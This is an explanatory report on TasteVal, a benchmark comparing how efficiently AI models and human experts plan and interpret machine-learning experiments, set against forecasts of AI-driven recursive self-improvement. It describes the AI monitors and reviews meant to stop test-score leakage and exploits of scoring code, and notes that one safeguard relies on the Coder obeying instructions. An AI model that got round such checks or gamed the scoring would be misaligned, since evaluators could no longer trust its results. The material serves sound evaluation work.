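# TasteVal: A Benchmark of How Well AI Models Plan and Interpret Experiments

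## What is TasteVal, and why test a model's research taste?

TasteVal is a benchmark of how well AI models plan machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so it can be used to compare different systems or track progress from year to year. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research published TasteVal in October 2026. It consists of eight research problems meant to resemble the work of leading AI companies. A model gets 40 hours of computing on a single chip for each attempt at a problem. A separate AI agent writes and runs all the code, and the same agent did this for the 24 human experts who worked on the same problems.

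Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first among the 20 models that Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated. It used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). By the same measure, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

### How a machine-learning experiment works

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training means giving the model examples and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce its error on those examples. Before training, a researcher has to decide things like which data to use and in what order, how large the model should be, and how big each adjustment should be (the learning rate). The researcher then trains the model, measures how well it does, changes something and trains again. Each round is an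 experiment. Some experiments involve no training, such as counting the near-empty pages in a dataset.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret because a model that had seen the solutions in training would have an advantage. They do publish one task that they left out of the benchmark, which gives a fair idea of the others. The researcher receives about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages, including cookie notices and spam, and has to choose 500 million of them to train a small language model with a fixed architecture. The score is the model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen, with all nine languages counting equally.

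A model has to be tested on examples it has not seen because it can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Researchers therefore split their data into three parts. The model learns from the training data, and the researcher uses the validation data to compare versions and decide what to try next. But if someone tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score, they have chosen it partly for its luck, and the score tends to overstate how good that version is. The score that counts comes from the test data, which are kept out of sight. In TasteVal, the model or person under evaluation sees validation scores throughout but never sees a test score.

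Most of this work runs on graphics processors, or GPUs, which are chips that do many simple calculations at once. A GPU hour is one hour of work by one GPU. TasteVal uses an Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres. Only time when the chip is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so reading papers or thinking about the next step doesn't use up any of them. A separate limit of 120 hours of ordinary time keeps the reading and thinking from going on indefinitely.

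Eight tasks are a small sample, and a different eight might have given a different result, so Jaffe and Sherburn report a 95% confidence interval. This is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. They calculate it by resampling. They draw eight tasks at random from their eight, allowing repeats, draw attempts within each task the same way, and recompute the result. They do this 1,000 times to see how much the answers vary. For Opus 5.5 the answers vary widely, mainly because results differ so much from task to task. The whole interval is above 1, the experts' level, which is good evidence that the model was more efficient than the experts on tasks like these. The size of its advantage is much less certain, since the interval runs from 15% more efficient to more than four times as efficient.

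### Implementation and taste

Jaffe and Sherburn divide AI research into two abilities. *Implementation* is the ability to write, debug and run an experiment's code. *Research taste* is the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. "Taste" here means something closer to judgement than to aesthetics.

TasteVal tests *experimental taste*, the part of research taste that involves designing experiments and interpreting results once the problem is given. It doesn't test how well a model decides what is worth working on, because every task specifies the problem.

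This ability matters so much because computing time is often scarce. Suppose Ana and Ben both attempt the nine-language task, each with 40 GPU hours, enough for 20 training runs of two hours each. Ben takes an unfiltered selection of text and uses all 20 runs to try combinations of learning rate and other settings. The first few runs improve his score, but the rest barely change it.

Ana starts with a simple selection that gives each language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, and looks at the nine errors separately. The pool holds only 12 million tokens of Zulu, against 1.47 billion of Chinese, so with equal shares the model trains on the same Zulu pages between four and five times. Ana uses one run to test whether that much repetition helps or hurts. Next she works on removing spam and cookie notices, which ought to matter in every language. When one run is plainly going badly after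 half an hour, she cancels it and saves the remaining hour and a half. After 20 GPU hours, her model is as good as Ben's is after 40.

The code in all of these runs may have been flawless. By Jaffe and Sherburn's definition, Ana has twice Ben's experimental taste because she reached the same score with half the computing. They therefore describe taste as a multiplier on computing power. A laboratory that doubled its researchers' experimental taste would reach the same result in half the time on the same machines. Writing code faster would not achieve this, because a two-hour training run would still take two hours.

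The distinction matters more as AI writes more of the code. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, though Anthropic says that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. How close it is depends a good deal on which part of research is slowest. Eight times as much code is a very large gain if coding was the bottleneck, but it helps much less if laboratories are mostly waiting for GPUs to finish experiments. In that case, choosing which experiments to run matters more.

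Forecasters have long known this but have still had to put a number on taste. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, they have until now used expert judgement, and TasteVal's main purpose is to offer a measurement instead. On October 12, 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited the result in the newsletter *Import AI 476* while explaining why full recursive self-improvement now seemed more likely to become possible in 2027.

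### The gap in earlier tests

Many benchmarks for AI research existed before TasteVal. The best known are end-to-end tests, in which an AI agent receives a problem and a computer and has to do everything itself. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, and compares agents with the human entrants on the public leaderboards. For these competitions, an agent has to prepare data, design a model, tune its settings and debug, all within 24 hours (*AutoMLGen*, 2025). RE-Bench (2024) has seven environments, and according to the survey *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), the goal in each is to lower a model's error or a program's running time.

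An advantage of these tests is that the agent commits to a choice before anyone knows how it will turn out, and a computer then determines the outcome. But the outcome is a single score for the whole job. An agent with a low score may have picked poor experiments, or picked good ones and coded them badly. Scores can also rise year after year through better coding alone, even if judgement doesn't improve.

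Testing judgement by itself removes the need for coding, but most attempts rely on existing papers. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) had models rank pairs of summarised papers by how fast each would gather citations. The models did badly, and the researchers suspected that citations were a flawed proxy for quality. Recognising a good result in a finished paper also differs from choosing the experiment that might produce one. TASTE (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which Anthropic published in August, avoids hindsight by using research proposals, but it scores models on whether they agree with experienced researchers, which doesn't show whether the preferred proposal would have worked.

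Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that, to their knowledge, no earlier benchmark tested taste before the outcome was known, against real outcomes, and separately from coding. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (August 2026) similarly finds that existing benchmarks concentrate on coding and execution, and that the few that touch on experimental design cover it in little depth. One of them, AAAR-1.0, has models write a brief list of experiments and grades it by simple matching.

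The claim still looks a little too strong, because separating ideas from code had at least one precedent. *FML-bench* (2026), which appeared in May and which Jaffe and Sherburn do not cite, has a loop much like theirs. An agent proposes an idea, a shared code editor makes the change, a shared system runs it, and the result feeds into the next idea. Only the decision about what to try next differs between agents. But *FML-bench* is meant to compare strategies for searching through ideas, and it starts each agent from an established method in public code. TasteVal's more distinctive features seem to be its new, unpublished problems and its comparison with human experts who worked under the same budgets.

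TasteVal makes that separation by splitting the work between two roles. The *Researcher*, the model or human under test, describes experiments in words and reads the resulting reports, but does not write or run experiment code. The *Coder*, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, implements and runs every experiment and is not told whether a human or a model sent it. Because every Researcher works with the same Coder, differences in score should mostly reflect the Researcher's choices. Scores also depend on whether the Researcher can describe an experiment completely enough for the Coder to follow without guessing, which is a useful skill but not quite taste.

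### Who made it

Jaffe and Sherburn give their affiliation as P-Zero Research and say nothing more about the organisation. Both co-wrote MLE-bench with ten others, so their complaint about end-to-end tests applies to their own earlier work. When that benchmark came out of OpenAI in October 2024, the best system tested, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, reached the level of a Kaggle bronze medal in only 16.9% of the competitions. Two other MLE-bench authors, Jun Shern Chan and Giulio Starace, commented on drafts of the TasteVal paper.

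Jaffe and Sherburn jointly led the project and built all the tasks, which took an estimated average of 30 hours each. Sahil Bhasin worked on the infrastructure for the main experiment, and Edward Burrowes gave operational support. Vincent Cheng led a side study of whether models can predict an experiment's result before it runs, and Duncan McClements did much of the research behind the paper's section on forecasts.

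Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead also helped design the evaluation. All three helped create the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. In that model, the speed of progress after AI has fully taken over coding depends heavily on how fast research taste improves, and the TasteVal paper uses its own growth rate for that improvement. Some of the people who helped design the test therefore had a use for its result. This is little cause for concern, since they were well placed to know which number was missing. It helps explain why TasteVal expresses taste in units of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted a score that forecasters could use directly in their models, and they rejected other measures partly because forecasters couldn't do this with them.

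Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, funded TasteVal. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, it also funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents.

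## What happens in a run, from the task to the final score?

A run is one attempt by one Researcher at one task. It starts with a written description of the goal, the data, the rules and the scoring method. The Researcher then proposes experiments one at a time, and the Coder carries them out, until the Researcher has used up its computing time.

### The eight tasks

Jaffe and Sherburn wanted problems that were new, difficult and open-ended, and that resembled the work of leading AI companies. A problem is open-ended if a better idea could still improve the score and there is no correct answer to find. Each problem also had to allow progress on a single H100, and its scoring had to be fast and give nearly the same result each time. Scoring a submission on both the validation and test data typically takes under 10 minutes.

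Consistent scoring matters because many improvements in a run are small. If the same trained model could get a noticeably better score when scored again, a Researcher couldn't tell a useful change from a lucky one. But these requirements rule out a lot of real research. For example, nobody with one chip and 40 hours could find out why a very large model becomes unstable after weeks of training.

Each task must pass three reviews. The first checks the written specification against a list of criteria before anyone builds the task. In the second, AI agents attempt the task, and reviewers check the attempts for technical faults, broken rules and false positives or negatives (presumably bad work that scores well and good work that scores badly). They also check for saturation, where agents already do so well that the task can't distinguish them from better ones. In the third, a person first tries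 to cheat, for instance by exploiting the scoring code, and then solves the task honestly. If a task fails any review, Jaffe and Sherburn either revise it and review it again or discard it. After the third review, human experts attempt the task, which then stays unchanged so that later models face the same problem as the experts.

Replacing a leaked task would mean repeating this whole process, which is another reason to keep the tasks secret. The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders have only one example, so they can't check whether the tasks are as varied or realistic as they should be.

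### The published example

The published task is the nine-language problem that Ana and Ben worked on, in which the Researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion. Each language comes from a different family, together they use five scripts, and the amount of text in the pool varies greatly between languages. The table shows how much of each language's text the model would train on if every language got an equal share of the 500 million tokens.

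| Language | Tokens in the pool | What an equal share (55.5 million tokens) would use |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin Chinese | 1.47 billion | 4% of the pool |
| German | 1.21 billion | 5% |
| Japanese | 890 million | 6% |
| Indonesian | 680 million | 8% |
| Arabic | 410 million | 14% |
| Korean | 240 million | 23% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 58% |
| Basque | 38 million | the whole pool, about 1.5 times |
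| Zulu | 12 million | the whole pool, about 4.6 times |

With equal shares, a Researcher could keep only the best twentieth of the German text. The Zulu text would already have to be repeated to fill its share, and removing the spam would mean repeating the remaining pages even more often. The Researcher doesn't have to use equal shares and may even leave a language out, but each language counts for a ninth of the score. Zulu makes up only about 0.2% of the pool, so a random selection of 500 million tokens would contain little more than a million tokens of it.

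The score is the model's average loss. A language model reads some text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. The loss is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows as the probability shrinks. A model that guessed blindly among the 50,257 tokens in this task's vocabulary would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. A loss of 4 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 55. The scoring script averages the loss over all the tokens in each language and then takes the mean of the nine results:

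score = (loss in German + loss in Indonesian + … + loss in Turkish) / 9

Lower is better. Cutting the loss in any one language by 0.09 improves the score by 0.01, whether that language is Chinese or Zulu.

The validation and test texts are much cleaner than the pool. They come from the multilingual dataset of filtered web pages introduced in *FineWeb2* (2025), and each set has about 750,000 tokens per language. A good selection therefore probably consists of the pages in the pool that look most like these texts. What looks clean depends on the language. *FineWeb2* warns that one fixed procedure can filter some languages badly, and its own procedure adjusts to statistics from each language. The code for that procedure is public and the Researcher has web access, so a Researcher could look it up and filter the pool in a similar way. The task's rules don't appear to forbid this.

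The rules forbid new text. The Researcher may delete lines, words or characters from a page, tidy the spacing and change the case of letters. It may use an existing AI model to rank the pages by quality, but not to write, paraphrase or translate any training text. It may use the validation pages only for measurement and can't include them in the selection.

Most other parts of the setup are the same in every experiment. The model is a scaled-down version of Qwen3-0.6B, an open model from Alibaba, and has about 33.5 million parameters. A fixed training script goes through the selected pages once, in the order the Researcher chose, and stops at 500 million tokens. The Researcher can adjust the learning rate and a few similar settings.

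### From proposal to report

Jaffe and Sherburn also publish an example of the Researcher and the Coder working together on this task. The Researcher begins with a plain experiment, so that it can later see how much careful selection helps. It describes the experiment in about 150 words, without code. Each language gets an equal share, and the Coder is to take whole pages in stored order, without filtering. When Zulu and Basque run out, it should start again from the first page. The Researcher also asks the Coder to shuffle the languages together with a stated random seed, use the default settings, and include in its report the loss for each language and how often its pages repeat.

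An AI monitor checks this description before the Coder sees it, and approves it. The monitor rejects a description if it contains code or low-level optimisations, if it dictates where the Coder should put its files, if it leaves research decisions to the Coder, or if carrying it out would reveal test data. A rejection uses no GPU time. The Researcher gets the monitor's reasons and can submit a corrected version.

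The Coder reads the task and the description, writes the code that builds the selection, and starts the training script. While the model trains, the Coder sends the loss to a live dashboard that the Researcher can watch. If the loss curve looks hopeless, the Researcher can cancel the experiment, which stops the Coder and everything it has started.

After training, the Coder scores the finished model on the validation and test data and writes its report. A second monitor checks that the report contains no test scores and no research judgement from the Coder. If it finds either, the Coder must fix and resubmit the report. Once the report passes, the Coder shuts down until the next experiment. Its files stay on the machine throughout the run, so its earlier code is still available.

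The Researcher now has nine losses to interpret. A higher loss in Zulu than in German doesn't necessarily mean that the model is worse at Zulu, because the software that splits text into tokens may produce longer pieces in one language than in the other, and longer pieces tend to be harder to predict. It makes more sense to compare the loss for the same language across experiments. If a new filter lowers the loss in seven languages but raises it in Zulu and Basque, it may have removed too many pages from these two languages, which have the smallest pools. The next experiment could then apply the filter only to the larger pools.

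Some experiments don't train a model. A Researcher can ask for statistics about the data or a cleaned-up version of it, and gets back a report without a score. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments of all kinds per run and cancelled one or two.

In early trials, the Coder sometimes stopped because of errors at the model provider or because it was making too little progress, so Jaffe and Sherburn added safeguards that restart it. Without them, a Researcher could have lost much of a run to problems unrelated to its choices.

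### Why the Coder may not help

The Coder is Opus 4.8, which has considerable taste itself and ranked fifth among the models when it worked as a Researcher. If GPT-4 told it to "remove the spam, then train" and the Coder picked a good way to recognise spam, GPT-4 would get credit for Opus 4.8's decision. The Coder is therefore not allowed to fill important gaps in the instructions. It must mark the experiment as failed and say what was missing, so that the Researcher can decide.

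For the same reason, the Coder can't try its own variants or change a setting that turns out not to work. It can repeat an experiment if its first attempt didn't follow the description, because that is a coding mistake.

The Coder also can't explain the results or suggest what to do next, because that is the Researcher's job and interpreting results is part of what TasteVal measures. For example, the Coder can't write that the Zulu loss probably rose because of repeated pages, or that more varied text might help. It can report numbers and mention bugs it fixed.

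The Researcher has matching limits and may not send code or read the Coder's code. Otherwise, a Researcher good at programming could gain an advantage by writing a faster program, and the score would again partly measure coding skill.

The line between research and implementation isn't always clear. Suppose a Researcher wants to remove pages that are nearly identical. The Coder can decide how to find them quickly, but how similar two pages must be before one is removed is arguably a research decision. The first monitor has to judge cases like this. Jaffe and Sherburn compared its decisions on 30 experiments with their own, and it agreed with them every time. This is a good result, but the sample is small, and a monitor that was wrong on one experiment in ten would still get all 30 right about 4% of the time.

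The monitor rejected many of the experiments that the weakest models proposed. GPT-3.5 proposed an average of 403 experiments per run, and the monitor rejected 233 of them. It rarely rejects proposals from recent models, but it rejected human experts' proposals fairly often, and three quarters of those rejections were for leaving out details.

The Coder, both monitors and the Liaison (an assistant that answers the Researcher's questions) are all Claude Opus 4.8. This could favour other Claude models if they describe experiments in a way that Opus 4.8 finds especially clear. The rejection rates show no sign of this, as the monitor rejected about 2% of proposals from each of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. However, the Coder could still understand one model's accepted proposals better than another's.

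Someone who can't read the code may also miss a flaw that the report doesn't mention. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by letting one model do both jobs, and found no clear difference in its efficiency.

### Who can see what

The Researcher and the Coder work from the same task description, but otherwise have access to different things.

| | Researcher | Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Training and validation data | Yes | Yes |
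| Test data | No | Yes |
| Scoring script and naive baseline (a deliberately weak solution) | No | Yes |
| Live training and validation curves | Yes | Yes |
| Experiment code and trained models | No | Yes |
| Validation scores | Yes | Yes |
| Test scores | No | Yes |
| Finished reports | Yes | Yes |
| The Researcher's own notes | Yes | No |

The Coder needs the test data to do the scoring, so test scores could leak into what it tells the Researcher. The server removes these scores from its responses to the Researcher, and the second monitor looks for them in reports. But that monitor reads only a report's main text, so keeping scores out of images and attached files seems to depend largely on the Coder following its instructions.

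The Coder can spend hours writing code or preparing data, and during that time nothing appears on the dashboard. A Researcher who can't tell whether the Coder is slow or stuck doesn't know whether to wait or cancel. It can ask the Liaison, which answers from a snapshot of the Coder's recent activity, including the GPU hours used so far and whether the GPU is busy. The Liaison can say, for example, that the Coder is still filtering the Arabic pages or that an error has held it up. Its instructions forbid it to reveal test scores, passwords or code, or to give research advice. It also can't pass anything on to the Coder, so the Researcher can't use it to change an experiment that is already running.

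Models asked the Liaison at least one question in 69% of their runs, and the median in those runs was four questions. All the human experts used the Liaison, and they asked far more questions.

### The two budgets

The first budget is 40 GPU hours. Time counts against it whenever Nvidia's monitoring tool reports GPU utilisation above zero. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines utilisation as the share of a short period, at most a second long, during which the chip was running at least one program. Utilisation doesn't measure how much of the chip the program used. An inefficient job that leaves most of the chip unused therefore uses up the budget as fast as one that uses all of it.

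This means some experiments use much less GPU time than others. Counting the near-empty pages in the Korean pool uses none, because it needs only an ordinary processor, so a Researcher can do as much of it as the other budget allows. Using a language model to rank 5 billion tokens of text by quality needs a GPU and could take hours that would otherwise go into training. A good Researcher might rank a small sample first to find out whether the ranking is useful.

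Scoring time also counts toward the budget. At 10 minutes per submission, scoring 24 submissions would take four hours, or a tenth of the budget, though it will often take less. This gives the Researcher a reason not to submit every slight variation.

The rules also require a Researcher to keep working until it has used all its GPU hours, even if it already has a solution it rates highly. This allows all Researchers to be compared at the same budget and gives credit to those that can still find improvements after 30 hours.

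The second budget is the 120 hours of ordinary time, which for a model includes waiting for the Coder to write code. Only 1.3% of model runs reached this limit, most often those of weaker models. The median model run took 48 hours. If the GPU was busy for 40 of those hours, it was idle for about eight.

The GPU budget is serial, meaning the Researcher has one GPU and runs one experiment at a time, so it can learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. Forty GPUs running for one hour would also use 40 GPU hours, but the Researcher would have to choose all 40 one-hour experiments before seeing any results, and couldn't change course if its first idea was wrong. Large AI companies do some of both, running many experiments side by side and using the results to plan the next batch, but TasteVal tests only the serial part.

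### Scaffolds

A language model by itself only produces text. To work as a Researcher, it needs a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools and shows it the results. Most of the models use a simple scaffold based on ReAct, a 2023 design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The model can search the web, open web pages, use a command line to read files and keep notes, and wait for an experiment to finish. The command line blocks Python and other commands that would let the Researcher run experiments itself.

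A long run contains more text than many models can take in at once, so the scaffold limits models to 200,000 tokens at a time. When a model nears the limit, the scaffold condenses the earlier history or drops the oldest messages, but always keeps the task instructions. Some models could handle up to a million tokens, but in early tests they did equally well with and without the limit.

The four oldest models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, can't use tools reliably over a long period, so they get a simpler scaffold called ReAct-Shim. At each step, the scaffold gives the model the task and the results so far, and the model only has to write a proposal for the next experiment. If the monitor rejects 15 proposals in a row, the run ends.

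Comparing GPT-4 with the latest models therefore also means comparing two scaffolds, which might matter if the simpler one held the older models back. Jaffe and Sherburn tested OpenAI's o1 and o3 with both scaffolds and found that each model did equally well with either. This is fairly reassuring, because if o1 doesn't benefit from the extra tools, GPT-4 probably wouldn't either. The result is weaker evidence of how much the strongest models would lose without those tools, but those models never use the simpler scaffold.

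In a side experiment, a third scaffold made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. The model had to keep working, rather than wait idly, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished.

### The official submission

By the end of a run, the Researcher may have 20 or more submissions with validation scores. It can mark one as official, and that submission's test score is the run's final score. If it marks none, the final score is the test score of the submission with the best validation score.

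The submission with the best validation score is usually, but not always, the sensible choice. Suppose one submission in the nine-language task has a validation loss of 3.950, after the Researcher tried 15 learning rates and kept the best result. Another has a loss of 3.952, and its selection of pages did well with every setting the Researcher tried. The first is ahead by so little that luck could easily explain it, so an experienced researcher might well choose the second. Making this judgement is part of interpreting results.

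Opus 5.5 marked an official submission in every run, GPT-5.2 in 65% of its runs and GPT-4o in only 2%. To judge how well the models chose, Jaffe and Sherburn measured how far the official submission's validation score was from its test score, and how much better the test score would have been if the model had picked its best submission. The weakest and strongest models did best on both measures, and those in between did considerably worse. The weak models' success may not reflect good judgement, because a model whose submissions are all much alike can't lose much by choosing the wrong one. One model, o3, stood out for sometimes marking a submission whose validation score was a poor guide to its test score, and sometimes passing over its best one.

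A submission also has to follow the rules. For each experiment, the Coder saves its code and notes in a folder that the Researcher never sees, and reviewers check these records for violations after the run. A submission that breaks a rule doesn't count, but the Researcher can still get a score from the rest of its work.

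## Who are the human experts, and how strong is their baseline?

TasteVal compares models' work with that of 24 people, so how impressive Opus 5.5's result is depends on who those people were and what conditions they worked under. If they were weak researchers or struggled with the unusual setup, even a mediocre model could appear to beat human experts.

### Recruitment and preparation

Every expert had research experience directly related to their task. They had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Microsoft Research and the University of Oxford. The list is strong, but Jaffe and Sherburn don't say how many people came from each place, how senior they were or how they were recruited, so the group could include both summer interns and heads of research teams. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models,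 includes the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited among the details to report, because recruitment can bias the sample. The standard doesn't cover machine-learning tests, but the same concern applies here.

Before the experts started a task, Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read about its field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review. During this time the experts had only a high-level summary of the problem. For a task like the nine-language one, the summary might mention choosing training text in several languages, but not the fixed model or the tiny supply of Zulu text. An expert could therefore learn the best published methods without getting a head start on the task itself.

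The experts then worked with the same budgets and the same Coder as the models. They were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Without this rule, the baseline would partly measure the taste of whichever model an expert consulted. TasteVal therefore compares models with unaided experts. An expert working with a good model might do better than either alone.

Jaffe and Sherburn don't describe how they enforced the rule against using AI. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark with a similar ban, the researchers hired biologists through the freelancing site Upwork, monitored them with its screenshot feature, and compared their answers with AI-written ones. A few undetected breaches in TasteVal would probably have made the models' lead look smaller, because help from a good model would have raised the experts' scores.

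### The best of about three attempts

At least two experts attempted each task, and the average was three. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt at each task as the expert baseline. This is more demanding than using the experts' average, as *ABC-Bench* does.

TasteVal averages a model's six runs at each task but keeps only the best human attempt, so a model comes out ahead only if its average score beats the best of about three people. Suppose three experts score 1, 0.7 and 0.4 on a task, on a scale where the naive baseline is 0 and the best expert is 1. A model exactly as good as this group, with a third of its runs at each of those scores, would average 0.7. It would appear to be 30% worse than the experts, although it is just as good as the typical one.

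Luck adds to the effect, since choosing the best attempt tends to keep good luck, while averaging six runs mostly cancels it out.

To calculate how quickly the experts reached a given score, Jaffe and Sherburn use the time of whichever expert got there first. Ben, who started tuning settings immediately, might reach a middling score after 5 GPU hours, while Ana, who spent her first hours on tests, needs 12. If Ana later overtakes Ben, the baseline uses Ben's 5 hours for the middling score and Ana's times for the higher ones. Combining times this way can make the baseline faster overall than any single expert, though it makes no difference at the highest scores, which only the best expert reached.

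The best of three experts is still far below the best expert there is. If the experts for a task are drawn at random from a large pool of similar people, a fourth from the same pool has a one in four chance of beating the best of the first three. For a task with only two experts, a third has a one in three chance. Adding one expert to every task would therefore raise the baseline on about two of the eight tasks, on average.

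Jaffe and Sherburn report a large variance in human performance. Eight of the 24 attempts set the baseline and so score 1 by definition, which means that some of the other 16 must have scored well below it. A benchmark with only one expert per task could easily have had one of those weaker attempts as its baseline, and models would have looked much better. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems whose best achievable score is far above what experts reach.

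The confidence intervals leave out this source of uncertainty, because the resampling behind them varies the tasks and the models' runs but treats the experts' results as fixed. The interval for Opus 5.5 starts at 1.15, and it would start at roughly 1 if a different group of 24 experts had needed about 13% less GPU time to reach the same scores. That wouldn't be surprising, given how widely the experts varied. The central estimate of 2.3 is much safer, because it would fall to 1 only if the experts had needed about 57% less GPU time.

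### Learning to work through the Coder

The literature review prepared the experts for the subject but not for the interface. In TasteVal, they have to settle every research decision in advance and put it into words, whereas researchers who write their own code can start with a rough idea and settle the details while typing.

The experts found this difficult. In the attempts that became the baseline, they proposed an average of 48.75 experiments per run, and the monitor rejected 5.62 of them, or about 12%, against about 2% for Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model, Claude Fable 5.1, sort the rejections of human proposals by cause:

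| Reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| The description left out necessary details | 75% |
| The expert sent an unfinished description by accident | 10% |
| The description specified low-level implementation details | 9% |
| Other errors | 6% |

Few of these look like failures of taste. Anyone using new software might send an unfinished description by mistake, and someone who leaves out the batch size may still know which one they want. The experts also improved with practice. Across all 24 runs, the monitor rejected a 69% smaller share of proposals in the last ten GPU hours than in the first ten. With that improvement, an expert who started with one rejection in every five proposals would end with about one in 16.

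Jaffe and Sherburn reply that a rejection uses no GPU time, so they don't see the rejections as clear evidence that the setup held the experts back. This seems right about the rejections themselves, since an expert could correct the description and resubmit it, and no expert ran out of ordinary time. The baseline attempts still had about 43 accepted proposals each, compared with 23 for Opus 5.5.

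But the rejections may be a sign that experts had trouble describing their experiments, which could also have wasted GPU time. If a description was complete but differed slightly from what the expert had in mind, the monitor wouldn't catch the error, and the Coder would spend GPU hours on the wrong experiment. An expert might also drop a promising idea because it was hard to explain without code. Both problems would probably have been most common in the first ten GPU hours, a quarter of the budget. Nobody has measured how much they affected the experts' results.

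The experts' use of the Liaison also suggests that they found it hard to work without seeing the code. They asked it a median of 28 questions per run, seven times as many as the models that used it did. Half the answers arrived within 15 seconds, so asking can't have slowed anyone down much.

The trial in which one model did both jobs doesn't answer the question, because people who are used to writing their own code could be hindered more than a model is when someone else writes it. Testing this would require some experts to attempt the tasks while writing their own code.

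### Would more time have helped the experts?

The median expert worked for 67 hours on a task, while the median model run took 48 hours from start to finish. With the literature review, a typical expert did about two weeks of full-time work. No expert reached the 120-hour limit, so a shortage of working hours can't explain why the best models did better. A shortage of GPU time might explain it, if people start more slowly than models but keep improving for longer.

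There was good reason to suspect this, because earlier tests had found the same pattern. RE-Bench (2024) compares agents with human experts under time limits, as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) notes. According to *PaperBench* (2025), RE-Bench's agents did better than the experts at first but fell behind when both had more time. *PaperBench* also found this in its own test of whether agents can replicate published machine-learning research.

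For the human baseline in *PaperBench*, eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning tried to replicate four papers. Each paper got three independent attempts, and the best one became the expert score, much as in TasteVal. Unlike TasteVal's experts, these participants wrote their own code and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's o1 took an early lead by writing a lot of code quickly, but made little progress after the first hour. The participants started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours.

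A limit on working time puts people at a disadvantage because they read and type slowly. TasteVal removes much of this disadvantage by limiting GPU time instead. But if the experts were still catching up when the GPU budget ran out, a larger one might have reversed the result.

Jaffe and Sherburn see no clear evidence of this in the scores during the runs. They stopped every run at 40 GPU hours, so this is a judgement about where the curves were heading. They also recalculated the results with every run cut off at various earlier points, to simulate smaller budgets. From 10 hours onwards, Opus 5.5's efficiency advantage stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 times, when it should have shrunk as the budget grew if the experts had been gaining on it. The old pattern doesn't seem to hold for the leading models on tasks of this size, though it may still hold for projects that last months.

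### What a stronger baseline would need

The simplest improvement would be to recruit more experts per task. The best of three random experts is, on average, better than 75% of their pool, and the best of nine would be better than 90%. Using nine per task would take 72 attempts instead of 24, at an average cost of about $9,100 per attempt. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends choosing the sample size with a power calculation, which estimates how many participants a study needs to reliably detect a difference of a given size. With more experts, Jaffe and Sherburn could also resample them along with the tasks and runs, so that the confidence intervals included the uncertainty from which experts happened to take part.

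Recruiting more people from the same pool would still not show how models compare with the very best researchers. If a handful of people at each company make most of the important decisions about experiments, the baseline would need to include some of them, and the paper would need to describe the participants' experience in enough detail for readers to see that it did. Such people are hard to hire for two weeks, and they may not be allowed to use what they know from their employers' unpublished work.

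It would be much cheaper to have each expert practise for a day on a spare problem, such as the published nine-language task, before the one that counts. Since rejections fell so much during the runs, a day's practice would probably prevent many of them, along with some of the misunderstandings that the monitor can't detect. It would also show whether the early trouble made the experts less efficient. If practised experts were no more efficient than the original ones, Jaffe and Sherburn's reply would be much more convincing.

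The baseline will also need updating. A model in 2028 will be able to read two more years of research than the experts could in 2026, so some of its lead over them will come from methods published after they did the work. Having a few new experts do the same tasks each year, with the same access to recent papers as the models, would show how much of the lead is due to those methods.

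## How is experimental taste turned into a number?

Jaffe and Sherburn give each model two scores. The compute multiplier measures how efficiently a model uses GPU time compared with the experts. The performance multiplier measures how good its final result is, regardless of how much GPU time it used. The expert baseline is 1 on both. They say a Researcher has twice the experts' taste when its compute multiplier is 2.

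### A common scale

Averaging a loss of 3.9 from one task with, say, an accuracy of 82% from another would make no sense, so test scores need a common scale:

rescaled score = (test score − naive baseline) / (expert baseline − naive baseline)

The rescaling puts the naive baseline at 0 and the expert baseline at 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that in the nine-language task the naive baseline had a loss of 5.0 and the best expert's submission had 4.0. A model with a loss of 4.5 would be halfway between them, so its rescaled score would be 0.5. A loss of 3.9 would give 1.1, and a loss of 5.2, which is worse than the naive baseline, would give −0.2.

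### Comparing two runs

The compute multiplier of a single run is a ratio of two times, both for reaching the same score:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert baseline needs / GPU hours the model needs

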